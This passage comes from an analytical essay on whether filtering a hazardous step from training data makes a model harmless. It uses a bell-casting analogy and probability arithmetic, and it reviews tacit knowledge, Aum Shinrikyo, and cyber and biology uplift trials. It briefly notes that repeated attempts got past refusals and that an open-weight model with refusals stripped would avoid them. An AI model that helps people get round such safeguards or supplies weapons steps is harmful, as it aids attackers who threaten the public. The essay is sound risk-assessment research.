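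The most skilled holders don't necessarily gain the most from a model, because they have the fewest mistakes left to correct. Suppose the model halves the chance of failure at each of the four remaining steps. A holder with a 0.1 chance of success at each step becomes about 9 percentage points more likely to complete all four, and so does a holder with a 0.95 chance. The largest gain, about 28 points, goes to someone with a chance of around 0.65 at each step. On these assumptions, the holder to worry about most is fairly competent but unreliable.

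The weakest-link rule gives a more reassuring answer for people held back by one bad step. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, discusses public goods for which the amount available to a community is the smallest amount any member provides. Applied to the bell, this rule makes the chance of success equal to the chance at the worst step. The bookish founder's chance is then 5%, and help with the profile, the mould and the tuning doesn't raise it. Under the product rule, the same help raises the chance from 3.6% to 4.7%, even with no improvement at the pour.

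The product rule is the better default for separate steps that can each go wrong, since a perfect pour does not repair a cracked mould, and a founder who cracks fewer moulds gets more chances to pour. The weakest-link rule is still a useful warning against treating all improved steps as equally important, because a model could help with three steps out of four and barely change the founder's chance of success.

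Even then, help with the other steps may indirectly improve the worst one. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study workers who divide a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some tasks, the workers can spend the time saved on the others. The bookish founder could likewise spend less time on moulds and more on practising the pour. If that practice raised the pour's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10, and the model raised each other step's to 0.98, the chance of a finished bell would be about 9%, up from under 4%.

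Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can notice a mistake and stop before they waste more effort on a defective item. A founder who finds a crack in the mould before melting any metal loses some clay and a few days, and can soon try again. A model that helps the founder notice problems early could therefore allow more attempts, even if it doesn't improve the pour.

### When the same people succeed at every step

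An analyst may have measured each step separately, on whoever was available, and then multiplied the averages. The result is wrong if the same people tend to do well at every step.

Suppose half of a group of beginner holders are handy, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of the four remaining steps, and half are clumsy, with a 0.1 chance. About 66% of the handy people finish and almost none of the clumsy ones do, so about 33% of the whole group finishes. Multiplying the group's average chance of 0.5 across the four steps gives only 6%, because it uses the average for everybody at every step. The people who have already made a sound mould are mostly handy, so their average chance at the pour is 0.82.

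This can change the uplift even more than it changes the baseline. Suppose the model raises the clumsy people's chance to 0.7 at each step and does nothing for the handy ones. The average at each step is now 0.8, the same as for the assisted beginner in the first table. But the share of the group who finish rises only from 33% to 45%, a factor of about 1.4. Multiplying the averages would give a rise from 6% to 41%, a factor of 6.6. An analyst who had only the average scores for each step could not tell which factor was correct.

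In the extreme case, everyone who succeeds at the hardest step also succeeds at all the others. The chance of finishing then equals the chance of succeeding at the hardest step, as in the weakest-link rule. This is an upper limit, because no chain can succeed more often than its hardest step.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that analysts represent a factor that affects several steps, such as an attacker's skill, as a separate part of the model. The method still leaves out some connections. For example, it treats the number of people who try as independent of the chance of success, although the paper acknowledges that better odds would probably attract more people. Anterola and colleagues likewise ignore correlation between the stages of an attack when they choose their figures.

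A step can also affect a later one without failing outright. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats every step as either a success or a failure, and lists as a limitation that this misses partial failures that make a later step harder. For example, a slightly damp mould might pass inspection and then spoil the casting when hot metal is poured in. Better advice on drying would improve the casting, but an analyst who recorded the mould as a success both with and without the advice would give the advice no credit.

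### Wrong advice

A model can also make people worse off. Suppose there is a chance w that it gives ruinous advice at a step, and the founder always follows it. If good advice would raise the chance of success at that step to 0.8, the actual chance is 0.8 × (1 − w). The beginner, whose chance alone is 0.5, is worse off with the model once w exceeds 37.5%. For the specialist, whose chance rises only from 0.95 to 0.97 with good advice, the limit is about 2%.

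If the model gives ruinous advice 5% of the time at every step, the specialist's chance of finishing a bell falls from 81% to 72%, while the beginner's still rises from 6% to 33%. In practice, the specialist would recognise much of the bad advice and ignore it. The beginner would follow more of it and may also receive more, since people who describe a problem badly tend to get worse answers. Uplift therefore depends on both the quality of the advice and the user's ability to judge it.

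Dependence on a model can also reduce performance over time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a mathematical study of skill, effort and AI assistance, derives conditions under which more assistance lowers a worker's long-run productivity. The result is theoretical, so it shows that negative uplift is possible but not how often it happens.

A filtered model's advice is probably weakest near the removed step. For the bell, it would be weakest on melting and pouring, because the right temperature depends on the alloy. Suppose bad advice there lowers the beginner's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, while the model's advice on the profile, the mould and the tuning still raises the chance of getting each right to 0.8. The beginner's chance of a finished bell is then about 20%, more than three times what it was without the model.

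## Who has the hazardous step but not the rest?

In the bell calculation, nearly all the added successes came from beginners who had the alloy recipe but were weak at everything else. The harmlessness argument depends on such people being very rare. They would be rare if knowledge were nested, so that anyone who knew the hard step also knew the easier ones, but not if different people held isolated pieces.

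The steps of a chain follow one another in time, but a person does not necessarily have to learn one to understand the next. Skills in school arithmetic mostly build on one another. A pupil who can do long division can nearly always subtract, because long division uses subtraction. The skills used in casting a bell are more separate. A potter may be able to dry a clay mould without cracking it, and a piano tuner may hear that a bell is flat, but neither skill depends on the other or on knowing the alloy.

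### Nested knowledge as a Guttman scale

Social scientists have a formal version of nesting called a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. Tasks form a Guttman scale if they can be ordered so that anyone who can do one task can also do every easier one. You can then tell from a person's score exactly which tasks they can do. For example, someone who scores three out of five can do the three easiest.

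A person may have or lack each of the five steps in casting a bell, which gives 32 possible combinations. A Guttman scale allows only six of them, one for each score from zero to five. If the alloy recipe is the hardest step, the scale allows only one of the 16 combinations that include it, the one with all five steps. Everyone who has the recipe can then do the other four steps, as the harmlessness argument requires.

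If the recipe is only the third hardest of the five steps, someone can have the recipe and the two easier steps but not the two harder ones. That person could benefit from a model's help, even though knowledge is perfectly nested. So the argument holds only if the removed step is also the hardest on the scale. The other four steps can be in any order, as long as everyone who has the recipe can do all of them.

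Real data rarely fit a Guttman scale perfectly, so researchers count the answers that break the pattern and usually accept a scale if at least 90% of the answers fit. This standard is too loose for judging the harmlessness argument. In a group of 1,000 people, 740 might have none of the five steps, 200 every step except the recipe, 10 all five, and 50 only the recipe. Each of those 50 people breaks the pattern with one answer out of five, so only 50 of the 5,000 answers don't fit, and the scale passes with 99%. But those 50 are the people the argument leaves out, and they outnumber the 10 who have every step.

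On such a scale, "hardest" means that the fewest people have the step, not that it was the most difficult to discover. A recipe can move from the top of the scale to near the bottom once it appears in a popular handbook.

### How people come to have one step

The harmlessness argument is strongest for someone who learned the hazardous step through training, since a course in metal casting would probably cover moulds and melting as well as alloys. But professional training is specialised. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of biological weapons programmes, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that each stage of such a programme needs different expertise. She adds that teams develop shared know-how that no single member fully has.

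In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could do bioweapons work. He told her it would be easy. When she asked him to go through it stage by stage, he kept adding things the group would need to know, including more kinds of expertise than one person could have. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. These scientists may have been thinking at first of the part they knew best, which would be natural if even insiders knew only parts of the process.

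Ouagrham-Gormley draws the reassuring conclusion from this that very few people could complete such a project. It gives less support to the harmlessness argument, because if specialists in one stage commonly lack the skills for the others, having the hard step is poor evidence that a person can manage without help. She doubts that a language model could give them enough help, but that is a separate question.

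People can also get a step without any training. A colleague or relative can tell them. Others will read it in a published paper or find it online. A different language model may supply it or lead them to it. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center lists help with searching the scientific literature as one way models lower barriers for inexperienced people. None of these routes requires the person to learn how to make a mould.

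### The removed step was usually public

Pretraining text comes largely from web pages, books and scientific papers. A filter can remove the description of a hazardous step only if someone wrote it down and the developer collected it, so in most cases the step had already been published. Filtering the training data does not remove the original document, and anyone who has read and understood that document has the step, whether or not they are a specialist.

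If nobody ever published the step, the model would probably have lacked it even without filtering, unless it could work the step out from other material. The filter may still have removed a lot of related text, but it would not be the reason the model lacks this step. So a developer who credits the filter with withholding a hazardous step is usually also admitting that people could find it elsewhere.

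It is harder to say how easily they could find the step. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, people with above-average search skills can already find much, if not all, of the dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications) that language models offer. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that published instructions for most of the relevant laboratory techniques have existed for decades. Both are general judgements about the field, not measurements of how many people could find a particular step.

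A step can also be public in different ways. One handbook might give the whole alloy recipe on a single page, or the recipe might be scattered across several documents. If a model could piece it together but hardly any reader had, a filter that removed the documents would withhold a recipe that few people held. The harmlessness argument is most plausible for steps like this, which are public only in pieces.

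### Does it take an expert to find the right document?

A defender of the argument can accept that the step is public and still deny that ordinary people have it. An ordinary person would first have to find the right document among many, recognise it, and understand it. Someone who wanted to cast a bell might find bronze recipes for bells, statues and cymbals, each written in the obsolete terms of a different trade. If they knew no metallurgy, they could easily choose the statue recipe and cast a bell that barely rang.

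Management researchers call the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it "absorptive capacity". *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, an article from the University of Cambridge, lists it among the traditional barriers that AI could erode. If this ability is scarce, people who find a hazardous step for themselves will be more capable than the general public, and they will be more likely than it first appears to know the other steps too.

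But the expertise needed to recognise a document covers only some of the steps. Choosing the right bronze for a bell takes some metallurgy, which would also help with melting and pouring the metal, but not with designing the bell's profile or tuning it.

Also, only one person needs this expertise. If a metallurgist posts online that the recipe in a certain old handbook is correct, readers can use it without being able to assess it themselves. The number of people who could identify the right document is therefore a poor guide to how many could eventually have the step.

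The open-book tests in "Deep Ignorance" suggest that a filtered model could explain a document once the user supplied it. It would be less help in choosing between two conflicting recipes, because the filter removed the knowledge that would show which one was right. The model could compare them only with whatever ordinary chemistry it still had. Recognising the right document is therefore harder for someone relying on a filtered model than for someone relying on an unfiltered one.

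Many people will be somewhere between having the step and lacking it. On a single attempt, someone with three equally plausible recipes gets, on average, a third of the uplift of someone who knows which one is right. They can try the other two later if a failed attempt takes little time and money and they can tell why it failed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group that had some of what it needed for a biological weapon and still failed. The main account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and calls the cult's programme the most extensive by any non-state group known at the time.

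The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in biology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Danzig and colleagues suspect that a contact at the programme head's old university also helped the cult. Research relevant to one of its aims had been published a few years earlier. Bleek stresses that parts of this account are speculative. Despite these advantages, the cult's biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody.

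The programme head's training did not prepare him for the other steps. He had specialised in a neighbouring branch of biology and lacked practical experience with the kind of organism the cult was using. Olvera likewise attributes the failure to specialists' lack of experience with the specific steps involved. An outsider would have expected a doctoral-level biologist with plenty of money to be able to do everything. On a Guttman scale, his advanced training would have wrongly implied that he could also do the easier work.

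Aum is a less clear example of someone who has the hard step and needs help with the others. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for the cult's failure is that it never succeeded at the first stage, and that several other problems would each probably have stopped it if it had. The case therefore shows that money, general training and access to some relevant research were not enough, but it leaves open how a group would have fared if it had completed the hardest step and struggled only with routine work.

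Some of the obstacles were not technical. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that how the work is organised and managed can decide whether a weapons programme succeeds, even when it has the relevant information and expertise. Secrecy makes the work harder to manage because people in a covert programme cannot share knowledge freely. She finds these constraints in Aum as well as in state programmes. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Aum's leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please the head of the cult, and that they shelved the programmes several times for fear of the police.

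Bad organisation cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the same cult made a chemical weapon and killed people with it. Danzig said at the launch of his report that a suitably trained person could follow a recipe in chemistry, whereas growing microbes took a "hands-on feel". His comparison suggests that how much a written step helps depends on the field, although the cult may also have had better chemists than biologists.

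Aum attempted all this before language models existed, so its history can't establish whether one would have changed the outcome. The cult moved on to large-scale production without evidence that the earlier work had succeeded. A competent adviser would have objected. A model might have done the same, or it might have encouraged a bad plan, and leaders who exaggerated their progress might have ignored a warning anyway. Better advice at one stage would also have left the cult with all its difficulties at the later ones.

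Bleek cautions against generalising from a single case, especially one this strange. He thinks the cult failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult, so a more careful group might do better. A commenter on Olvera's essay similarly objects that incompetence on this scale may not happen again. Some people also succeed at technical work beyond their training. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) discusses an extremist who managed complex chemistry.

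### How much do models help people at different skill levels?

More direct evidence comes from trials that gave some people a language model and compared them with others who had none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned one on cyberattacks from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to leading models. The participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted practice challenges that included three complete attack chains.

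The models made little measurable difference to whether people finished. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Almost nobody in either skill group completed the harder chains, with or without a model. On the easiest chain, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

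The difference between 18 and 5 points is weak evidence. If there were as many novices as technical participants, each combination of skill and access had only about 40 people. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more about one time in ten.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to get started rather than improving their work equally throughout. Among those who finished a challenge, novices with a model were 2.2 times as fast as novices without one, and technical participants with a model were 1.4 times as fast as those without, but these differences were not significant either. If the pattern is real, a model's help with early, ordinary steps gets more people started, but most of them still get stuck later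 in the chain. A novice who already had a hard later step might get past that point, but the trial did not test this.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that half of the participants with access to a model had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up attempts. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model and removed its refusals would not have lost time on these attempts, so the trial may underestimate how much a model would help them.

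The results also go out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when the program got stuck. Nobody was defending the targets, but the challenges included several that nearly all the human participants had failed a few months earlier.

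When a model can carry out the remaining steps itself, a person who has one hazardous step could give it to the model and would need much less skill at the rest. This is a serious problem for the harmlessness argument in fields where all the work is done on a computer. The models in this test were unfiltered, though, so the test did not measure how well a filtered model would use a step the user supplied. The result also does not transfer directly to bell casting or laboratory biology, where someone has to do the physical work.

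In biology, a review of eleven uplift trials from the middle of 2026 concluded that novices have the most to gain from models, while experienced people get furthest with them. In one study, novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tests as novices without them. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctoral-level training. Their written plans scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model, about 1.7 times the 0.37 scored with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable.

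These figures don't prove that novices benefit more, because the tasks were different, and people who start from a low score can multiply it more easily. One trial that compared skill levels on the same tasks suggests that experts benefit more. In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 50 experts and 50 students, while the rest had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. Experts may ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of participants' conversations with models, found that wrong advice was common in at least one laboratory trial with novices.

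The review found no laboratory trial that measured how much models help people with some biology experience. *Bio hazards* (2026), an article on AI and bioterrorism, also reports a lack of good data on whether models help experienced people more than novices. It says many researchers, including Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, worry particularly about people with some expertise. Such people resemble the fairly competent but unreliable bell founder, who gained the most when a model halved the chance of failure at each step.

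Even a trial of such people would not quite measure how much a filtered model helps those who already have the hazardous step. Trials usually sort participants by general skill or education, which is a poor guide to whether they have one particular step. A novice may have read it somewhere, and an expert in a neighbouring field may never have come across it. Researchers would have to record which steps each participant already had.

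## Are the remaining steps limited by facts or by skill?

Someone can have complete instructions for a procedure and still be unable to carry it out. A bell founder may have read that the metal should enter the mould in one steady stream and still be unable to pour it that way. The harmlessness argument depends on the assumption that holders could manage the remaining steps without a model. That is plausible if those steps require only facts that anyone can look up. If they require skill, holders may well need help, but a model that communicates in text may be unable to give it.

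### Knowing more than we can tell

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down for others to follow. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, and people usually learn it by practice or from a teacher. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, and his *The tacit dimension* (1967) begins from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

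In a journal paper, Polanyi explained how people can have a skill they can't fully describe. To attend to one thing, we rely on our awareness of many others, and we may be unsure what those others are. An experienced foundry worker might judge from the metal's colour and movement that it is ready, and be right nearly every time, without being able to list the signs.

### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

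The sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of knowledge passes between people by following attempts to copy a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970 (*The TEA Set*, 1974). In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. The laser suited his study because success was easy to recognise.

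Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone from one. Even then, they often failed at first and had to go back with more questions. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but could not make it run and gave up.

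In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins said that one of the details people missed was that the wire to one electrode had to be short. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold a heavy component close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, which made the wire too long. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not show wire length.

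Written information could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to achieve this precision found the machining impossible. Another shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that co-operation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

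Some of the missing knowledge was secret. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, though the laboratory had begun by telephoning the authors. The study therefore shows that the early descriptions were inadequate, not that an adequate one was impossible.

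### What can words and pictures convey?

Collins later concluded that he had been treating several kinds of knowledge as one, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society or group.

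Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. The table applies these three categories to casting a bell.

| Kind | Example | Could text or images convey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | A foundry always warms its moulds, and nobody thinks to tell a visitor | Yes, once someone realises that it matters |
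| Somatic | Pouring from a heavy ladle without a pause | They could describe the movement, but the learner would still have to practise |
| Collective | Judging whether a slightly rough bell is good enough to sell | Only in part, because the standard comes from others in the trade |

Relational knowledge is the kind a language model is best able to supply. According to Collins, much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. It seemed as mysterious to them as the other kinds because they could get it only by talking to someone who had it. A person struggling with a procedure therefore can't easily tell whether they need years of practice or one more sentence of explanation.

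A model can supply that sentence only if it exists somewhere or follows from something the model learned. Researchers at the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them, so they could not have told a visitor everything that mattered. A model trained on their articles would have had the same gaps. It might still have identified the long wire as a possible problem, since general books on electronics explain how wire length affects a fast electrical pulse.

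Somatic knowledge is different because describing a skill doesn't transfer it. Engineers can write down the physics of balancing a bicycle, but someone who learns the equations still has to practice to ride one. A model could at most suggest exercises and explain what the learner was doing wrong.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) identifies knowledge that people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel, but not with words, diagrams or photographs. If a model accepts images, a learner can send it a picture of their own failed casting and ask what went wrong. This is closer to pointing than a printed photograph is, and it may reveal something the learner would not have thought to mention, but it does not help with anything the learner has to feel.

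The sapphire in the title is a case where in-person contact seems to have been necessary. Scientists in Moscow claimed to have measured how long a sapphire crystal vibrates after it is set ringing, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory obtained readings nearly as high. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian scientist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still had no success. The Russian returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work the team obtained a high reading. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

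Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay. The Russians had also let others think that their crystals might be special. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial about the same case, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Still, scientists achieved in a few weeks of working side by side what they had not managed from two decades of publications.

The visits also led the Glasgow team to trust the Russian results before they had seen a high reading, and they kept trying through months of failure. People who already have the hazardous step may have a similar advantage in the remaining ones. A foundry worker who is sure of the alloy recipe, for example, will look for the fault in the mould or the pour rather than risk wasting months changing the metal.

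### Do weapons programmes depend on tacit knowledge?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied these ideas to nuclear weapons in their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in a limited sense, because anyone who wanted to build them again would have to rediscover part of the craft. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess weapons threats, has made a related argument about biological weapons.

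Ouagrham-Gormley gives two Soviet examples in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed two biological weapons and sent them to other facilities for production, with extensive written protocols and samples. Neither facility could produce its weapon until the designers came to help. One facility took five years to succeed. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in the local staff's knowledge, but adapting the protocol to the site took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original.

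These examples count against the claim that people who already have the hazardous step could manage alone. The staff had the whole procedure in writing, not just its hardest step, and a state's resources, yet they still could not finish without help. But Ouagrham-Gormley chose the examples to illustrate her point, so they don't show how often such transfers went smoothly. A state seeking industrial-scale production also takes on a harder task than a small group might.

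The three years of adaptation illustrate her broader argument that no protocol works unchanged everywhere. Water, equipment, materials and staff skills vary between laboratories, and scientists write a protocol for their own. Similarly, a metal caster who follows a distant foundry's instructions exactly may find that the mould cracks because the local clay shrinks more as it dries.

A filtered model could help with the clay, since it still has ordinary knowledge about moulds. It would be less useful if the removed step needed adapting. Suppose the founder has only scrap copper that already contains some tin. The handbook's recipe is then wrong for this metal, and the founder needs to know how the proportions affect the sound, which the filter removed along with the recipe. People who already have the step may therefore have a version that does not quite work for them, so filtering protects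 against them somewhat more than it would if the step were a single fact.

Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a team's shared know-how tends to disappear when its members separate, and that some tacit knowledge lies in the way an organisation works. If she is right, no single person or model could teach all of it.

### The case that the barrier is overrated

In their 2025 report, Brent and McKelvey argue that governments and AI developers should stop counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that they define it as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily put into words, and that it stops being tacit once someone does. They propose dividing the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and asking whether a model could give useful guidance on each. Based on their own conversations with leading models of late 2024, they conclude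 that the models could give meaningful help.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb. According to the summary of the report, his notes show that he needed more than written instructions, since he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out why something had failed. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations in much of virology.

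Breivik's success proves that an untrained person can learn considerable practical skill alone. It does not show how often people succeed, because those who give up rarely leave a record. Complexity is also an imperfect measure of the tacit knowledge a task requires, since a long task may consist of steps that are easy to describe, while a short one may depend on touch. Olvera notes that a trace of contamination usually does not matter in chemistry, but in biology an unwanted organism can multiply and ruin the work.

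The example also poses a problem for the view that models are dangerous, because Breivik managed without a language model. If many people who already have the hazardous step were as persistent and capable as he was, they could do the rest alone, as the harmlessness argument claims, though a model might still save them time.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, make a different objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing with four colleagues on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment needs. They think the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection.

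Practitioners disagree about how hard even elementary techniques are to learn. Olvera describes biology as an apprenticeship, in which students may need more than 50 attempts to learn to move small amounts of liquid properly. A commenter who has worked with DNA replies that her account is slightly exaggerated, and that basic co-ordination is enough for most solutions. The two may have different tasks or different standards of success in mind. Expert biologists may also underrate what they know, because people often forget how they learned a skill they use every day.

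Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey treat it as a collection of capabilities that someone could explain. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this definition is too narrow because it covers only what scientists can tell each other and leaves out habits they don't know they have. In Collins's terms, Brent and McKelvey are describing relational knowledge, and her objection mostly concerns the other kinds of tacit knowledge. Both could be right about different steps of the same procedure.

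### Why a skill bottleneck cuts both ways

If skill limits the remaining steps, holders cannot complete them just by looking up facts. Their chance of completing them without a model is therefore lower than the harmlessness argument assumes, which leaves more room for improvement. But the need for skill also limits how much text can improve that chance. In the formula for uplift, r × (T − S), it lowers both S, the chance without the model, and T, the chance with it.

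People on both sides of the debate tend to mention only one of these effects. Those who say a model is safe because laboratory work takes years of practice also concede that people who have a hazardous step may be unable to finish alone. But if the skills are easy to acquire, as others say, it is unclear why those people would need a model to acquire them. The uplift is greatest when the remaining steps are hard for a person alone but someone with experience could talk that person through them.

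Even when all the facts are public, asking a model differs from looking them up. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting contrasts getting all the information in one answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Someone searching also has to know what to search for. The laser builder with a long wire would not have searched for information about its length, because nothing suggested that it mattered. An adviser who asked how the parts were arranged might have found the fault in a few minutes.

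### Diagnosis or dexterity?

How much a model helps a holder depends on which skill the holder lacks. Diagnosis and troubleshooting are largely reasoning from signs to causes, which people can discuss, while dexterity and perception need practice. Two founders with the same chance of success alone could therefore benefit very differently from a model.

Suppose a good pour requires sound judgement about the mould and the metal, as well as steady handling of the ladle. The first founder has a 10% chance of judging everything correctly and an 80% chance of handling the ladle well. The second has an 80% chance of judging everything correctly and a 10% chance of handling the ladle well. Each has an 8% chance of a good pour. If a model raises the first founder's chance of judging correctly to 70%, the chance of a good pour rises to 56%. If it raises the second founder's chance of judging correctly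 to 95%, the chance of a good pour rises only to 9.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why we can't infer how much a model would help from a low success rate without one.

The first founder resembles a trained metalworker who has never cast a bell. The equivalent in biology would be someone with good general laboratory skills who is new to a particular procedure. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, although the experts would still have to test the advice in the laboratory. She is much more doubtful that the tools would help novices, who would lack the skill to use even good advice.

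It can be hard to tell from a failed experiment which skill was missing. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined one task in a laboratory trial with novices, who had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. In the original figures, 56 participants with access to a model appeared to have chosen correctly, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41%, rather than about 21%. Many of the failures that seemed to reflect poor practical skill began with a wrong choice that good advice could have prevented.

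Troubleshooting falls between fact and skill, because people learn it mostly through experience but can often put it into words. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* calls it an essential skill that nobody can get from a textbook alone, and reports that recent models match teams of top virologists on a written test of it. But a written question already includes the relevant observations. At the bench, a novice may not notice that a liquid is slightly too cloudy, and so wouldn't know to ask about it.

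Good diagnosis can also make practice more productive. Olvera says that a person working alone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to understand why their experiments were failing, or might never understand. Someone who learns the cause after each failure can correct it and practise the right movement, so text advice may gradually improve manual skill that it cannot teach directly. This would take time, materials and correct advice. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera judges that AI helps substantially with only the first of the difficult stages and that the others are physical work requiring laboratory skill.

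This limit could weaken as technology changes. Collins describes how difficult experiments become routine when scientists learn which details matter, or when someone builds the method into a machine. Revill and Jefferson find that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Olvera expects AI systems to watch video of laboratory work and give feedback as it happens, and she notes that pharmaceutical companies already use automated equipment for particular tasks. Experts still have to calibrate that equipment for each new task, so it does not make up for a novice's lack of skill. If anyone could set up such a machine, it would handle the steady pour, and the bell founder would mainly need to know what instructions to give it and what to change when a bell came out badly.

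## What happens when everyone is given the key piece?

A trial could measure how much a model helps people who already have the missing step by giving everyone the step and only some of them the model. No published trial appears to have done this with a filtered model. Two studies of unfiltered models come close, because all the participants started with something a beginner would struggle to find or make, which was a scientific paper in one study and a prepared biological sample in the other.

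### Novices and models at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The study was part of a larger trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Participants worked entirely at a desk on eight sets of tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Those with models could switch between several leading ones from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results.

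Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with a model and tasks without one. The written results therefore come from many answers by very few people. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks, usually one each, either with models or without.

Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this is not the same as being 4.16 times more accurate, which is how the paper's summary describes it. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. The paper's own adjusted accuracies rise from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.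 The two measures are close here only because accuracy was low; with the same odds ratio, someone who was right half the time would reach 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate.

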